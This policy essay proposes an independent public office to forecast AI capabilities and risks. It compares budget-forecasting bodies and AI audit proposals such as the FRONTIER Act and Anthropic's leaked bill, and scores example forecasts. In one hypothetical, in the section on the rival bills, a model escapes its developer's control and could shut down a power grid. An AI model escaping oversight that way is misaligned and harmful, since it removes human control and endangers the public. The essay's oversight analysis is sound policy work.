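Pay is a harder problem. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, half of what Anthropic has offered for entry-level jobs. Congress already lets some agencies, including the main supervisor of national banks, set their own pay scales, and it could do the same here. Forty people at $400,000 each would cost $16 million a year, which is very little compared with the industry's spending but more than the budget of CAISI, the American centre that tests models.

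Funding fixed for several years would stop a legislature from using the next budget to punish an office for one unwelcome report. A fixed term for the director is meant to give similar protection from a president, but it is weak on its own. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published poor employment figures and with more than two years left in her four-year term.

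The people who know most about AI have often worked at a developer and own its shares, so a conflict-of-interest rule that banned former employees would exclude most of them. A more sensible rule would require new staff to sell their shares, declare their past employers and wait a year or two before joining a company they had studied.

Finally, the office would need a duty to publish, with an exception for real secrets. It should decide what counts as a secret, after hearing from the company, and tell readers what kind of material it left out.

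### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because it was voting on technologies that only the executive branch and industry understood. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director to a six-year term. Its staff wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to computers in schools. The reports usually set out options and left the choice to Congress.

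The Office of Technology Assessment was most useful when a government department had a stake in its findings. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter judged the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect defence too remote to serve as a basis for policy. When the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, the office had outside experts review it and kept it in print. As of 2026, no country has built such a defence.

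Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut its spending, and the following year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The office cost about $22 million a year, or nearly $50 million in today's money. Some members had complained that its reports arrived too late, since many took about two years. Others thought it favoured Democrats, although its board had equal numbers from each party. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

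The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created two years after the technology office, has survived similar anger. In 2017, after a dispute over its estimates of health care bills, the House voted down a proposal to abolish the division that produces them. Congress closed the technology office without delaying any votes, but the CBO has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, and Congress's budget rules depend on those estimates.

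A government office that forecasts AI would therefore be safer from closure if some regular decision required its forecast. For example, rules on AI usually apply only to models above a certain size, and officials have to decide every year or two whether that size is still right. If the law required them to use the office's forecast, closing the office would immediately disrupt that decision.

### Taking forecasts away from optimists

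Finance ministers, like AI companies, gain from optimistic forecasts, because a forecast of fast growth makes tax cuts and new spending look affordable. In 2011 the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel published *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, which compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened.

| How far ahead | Average overestimate of annual growth | Average overestimate of the budget balance |
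|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 years | 1.1 points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 years | 1.8 points | 1.5% of GDP |

An error of 1.5% of GDP is £45 billion in an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of Britain's. The bias in government budget forecasts grew with the length of the forecast and was worse during booms. It was also worse in euro countries, which had promised to limit their deficits. A government that expected to break the limit could change its forecast instead of its budget. AI rules could likewise encourage a company to understate the risks in its forecasts if they impose stricter duties once it predicts that its models will become dangerous.

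Chile's official forecasts were an exception to the over-optimism Frankel found elsewhere, even in the boom of 2002 to 2007. From 2000 the government aimed for a budget surplus after adjusting for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. It asked one panel of independent experts to estimate the economy's normal output and another to estimate the average copper price over the next ten years. For copper, officials dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. The government saved money during the boom and could spend it in the recession that followed.

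Chile's panels answered narrow factual questions, and elected politicians chose the budget target. Later governments loosened that target and ran deficits, which the panels had no power to prevent. Chile is only one country, and a government willing to set up such panels may already have been unusually careful.

Later studies covered more countries. In 2013 Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments made their most over-optimistic budget forecasts when their deficits were already above the limit, and that this bias was smaller where an independent body made the forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with independent fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. These results are open to the same doubt about which governments choose to create such bodies.

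In 2010, Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). By law, the OBR has a right to the government information it needs and must assess its past forecasts every year. The finance minister appoints its leaders, but a parliamentary committee can veto an appointment or a dismissal.

In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Partly because the forecast was missing, investors sold government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England had to step in, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the OBR can assess major measures even if a chancellor does not ask.

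The OBR has still made large errors. For most of the 2010s it expected British productivity growth to recover, and it repeatedly had to lower its forecasts. The CBO finds its own economic forecasts about as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. Independence seems to remove one cause of error, but honest forecasters can still be wrong in the same direction for a decade.

### How AI differs from a budget

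A budget office has far better evidence than an office forecasting AI would. Tax receipts arrive every month, the government already holds the data, economic records go back many decades, and economists largely agree on how to measure growth. The most useful data series on AI go back only a few years, a few companies hold the rest of the evidence, and people still disagree about what AGI means. A budget office can also check its growth forecasts against a new result every year, but AGI will arrive only once.

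Frankel's remedy also worked by taking budget forecasts away from the government, which had a stake in them and a bias in a known direction. An AI forecasting office would need to be independent of both developers, whose incentives are mixed, and the government, which may want to reassure voters, impress a rival country or punish a company.

### Who pays, who chooses and who must prove it

The leading proposals are for assessing existing models rather than forecasting later ones. They matter to forecasting because assessors would see the company data that forecasters need. A finding that a model may soon cause a disaster is also a risk forecast, and the law has to specify whose forecast prevails.

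The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a federal body to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies and assign auditors to them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorise several competing private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Anthropic (2026) set out its own plan in June, and in October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The main bill already before Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security.

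| Proposal | Who pays the assessor | Who chooses the assessor | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a common fund | The clearinghouse | Auditors must show that they meet its standards |
| Ball's private bodies | Developers that opt in | The developer, from an authorised list | The developer must show that it took extra care |
| Anthropic's June plan | Government or a common industry fund, as options | The developer, or a random draw in high-stakes cases | Evaluators must certify their independence |
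| Anthropic's leaked bill | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result | The developer, from evaluators that certify themselves | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court before it can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, which hires the assessor | The developer, from a licensed list | Assessors must show independence to get a licence; the department can block a model first and justify it afterwards |

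The clearinghouse is the only one of these designs that always takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. That matters more than who pays, because a company that can choose its own auditor can choose a lenient one without bribing anyone. But if the fees are optional, a developer unhappy with its auditors could leave, so the law would have to require the clearinghouse's audits, or customers and insurers would have to insist on them.

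Under Ball's plan, a developer that left the scheme would lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give the private bodies power over companies that METR lacks. Ball wants the bodies to compete on cost as well as on standards, and says the plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government would have to enforce those safeguards on bodies that could lose customers to competitors.

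### The leaked bill and its rival

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported the proposal on 16 October. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds. The two bills differ mainly in what happens when someone thinks a model has reached those thresholds.

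If an assessor concluded, for example, that a model on sale could shut down a power grid if it escaped its developer's control, both bills would give the assessor 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could then suspend the model immediately if there was no time to hear from the developer first. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to produce adequate evidence. This emergency suspension would expire after 45 days at most, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

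Under the leaked bill, the department would have to go to a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

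A judge barred from deferring to the officials or the evaluators must still rely on someone's technical evidence, and the developer's witnesses will usually know the model best. The leaked bill would therefore probably increase developers' authority over risk forecasts in the cases where that authority matters most.

Anthropic's June plan was stricter about evaluators. It suggested exploring licences, having officials rate evaluators to stop companies choosing lenient ones, and a waiting period before evaluators could take jobs with developers. According to Hashim, the leaked bill has no licences and does not let the department set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim also considers the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models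 and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, and Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had to switch them off for every customer. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who often oppose AI regulation, called this kind of unexplained intervention horrible for AI in general. The June plan had already listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard. The FRONTIER Act instead addresses this danger by making its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

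Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called the part that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

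The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses too. Assessors hired by the developer would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is partly a question of values. An assessor would lose its licence if it approved a model whose risks proved unacceptable, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Because false alarms carry no such penalty, a cautious firm could protect itself by finding fault with everything. A Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes, penalises both false reassurance and false alarms.

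The act also would not require anyone to publish a forecast. The under secretary's annual report to Congress would cover past incidents. Every two years, the under secretary would review which models and companies the act covers, but could only raise the thresholds for coverage. Anthropic notes in its June plan that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall. A yearly public forecast would be useful for that review if Congress let officials lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

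The bill, HB9925, went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI supports the independent audits it would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then take over the majority. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that an industry coalition has already asked the new members to act.

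### A yearly forecast, worked through

Suppose Congress had an AI forecasting office that published answers to 20 questions every December. One question might be how long a software task the best publicly released model will be able to complete with 80% reliability at the end of the following year, measured by the time the task would take a skilled person.

On METR's measure of task length, models reached three hours in April 2026. If that length doubled every four months, it would be about 12 hours in December 2026 and 96 hours in December 2027. If growth slowed after December 2026 to the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the length would be only about 39 hours a year later. A result of 60 hours would fall between these two projections. The office would give a probability for each of several possible lengths at the end of 2027, and the law would require the largest developers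 to do the same.

| Task length at the end of 2027 | Office's probability | A developer's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 24 hours | 95% | 99% | Yes |
| At least 48 hours | 65% | 90% | Yes |
| At least 96 hours | 35% | 70% | No |
| At least 192 hours | 10% | 30% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.064 | 0.148 | |

Lower scores are better, so the office wins. If the result had been 100 hours, the developer would have won, with a score of 0.048 to the office's 0.139. Using several lengths also gives partial credit to a forecaster who is slightly wrong.

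To make this forecast, the office would need tests that no developer had trained its models on. A 96-hour task takes a person 12 working days, so building enough of them and timing people on them would be slow and expensive. The office would also need the companies to disclose the size and dates of planned training runs, how they divide chips between research and customers, and measures of research speed that every company calculated in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would supply little of this. It requires large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but not their computing plans.

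The office should publish two sets of probabilities, one its staff made from public data and another they made after seeing the companies' data. Comparing their accuracy would show how much inside knowledge improves a forecast, which nobody has been able to measure. A few questions with five-year deadlines would test whether the advantage shrinks for longer-range forecasts, as the arithmetic of doubling times suggests.

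The answers to the 20 questions would be correlated, as benchmark scores are. With an average correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as three independent questions, so five years of forecasts would be equivalent to about 15. The office could widen the range of questions by asking about employment, revenue and the number of serious incidents that companies report to the government. It could not score a forecast of human extinction, and should say so beside any estimate it gives of that risk.

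### Objections

A government office could revise its forecast in any month, because a forecast binds nobody and the procedures that slow down regulation apply only to rules. The OBR usually prepares a full budget forecast in about ten weeks. Government is still often criticized as too slow, and many Office of Technology Assessment reports took two years. If the ability in the example doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time. Slowness is a bigger problem for whoever has to act on the forecast. Dickinson says that making American regulations has become so laborious that agencies avoid updating them. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, and in that time the same ability would nearly triple.

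Some experts would also leave for the companies, but forecasting AI does not require many people who could lead a frontier laboratory. Fairly junior respondents to a website's survey and a small non-profit were among the better forecasters of 2025. The office would need a few people who know what to ask the companies, and higher pay could probably attract them for several years. The greater danger is that an employee softens a forecast in the hope of a job at one of the companies. Scoring forecasts publicly would eventually reveal a consistent slant, but it would not show the cause.

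Politicians or the industry could take control of the office. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, will greatly weaken neutral oversight by federal agencies. Congress could avoid part of this problem by placing the forecaster in the legislative branch, like the CBO. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the Commerce Department would have to collect the companies' data and pass it on. Congress could still close the office, as it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

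The industry's influence would be less visible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the policy framework that OpenAI published in June, observes that the framework leaves most of the work to the state while incumbent companies remain indispensable partners. A forecaster that got all its data from those companies would be exposed to information capture. The two sets of probabilities would help readers see when company data had changed the forecast, and in which direction.

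Secrecy is the most serious objection, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its November report. The FRONTIER Act would let officials challenge a redaction, and the under secretary would have 30 days to rule, reading the full text if necessary. But the act would also exempt the assessments from public-records requests. An AI forecaster would face the same limits on its evidence, but it could publish its probabilities without revealing a company's secrets, especially if it combined data from several developers. Readers would have to trust its reasoning for the first few years, until enough of its forecasts had been scored to judge it.
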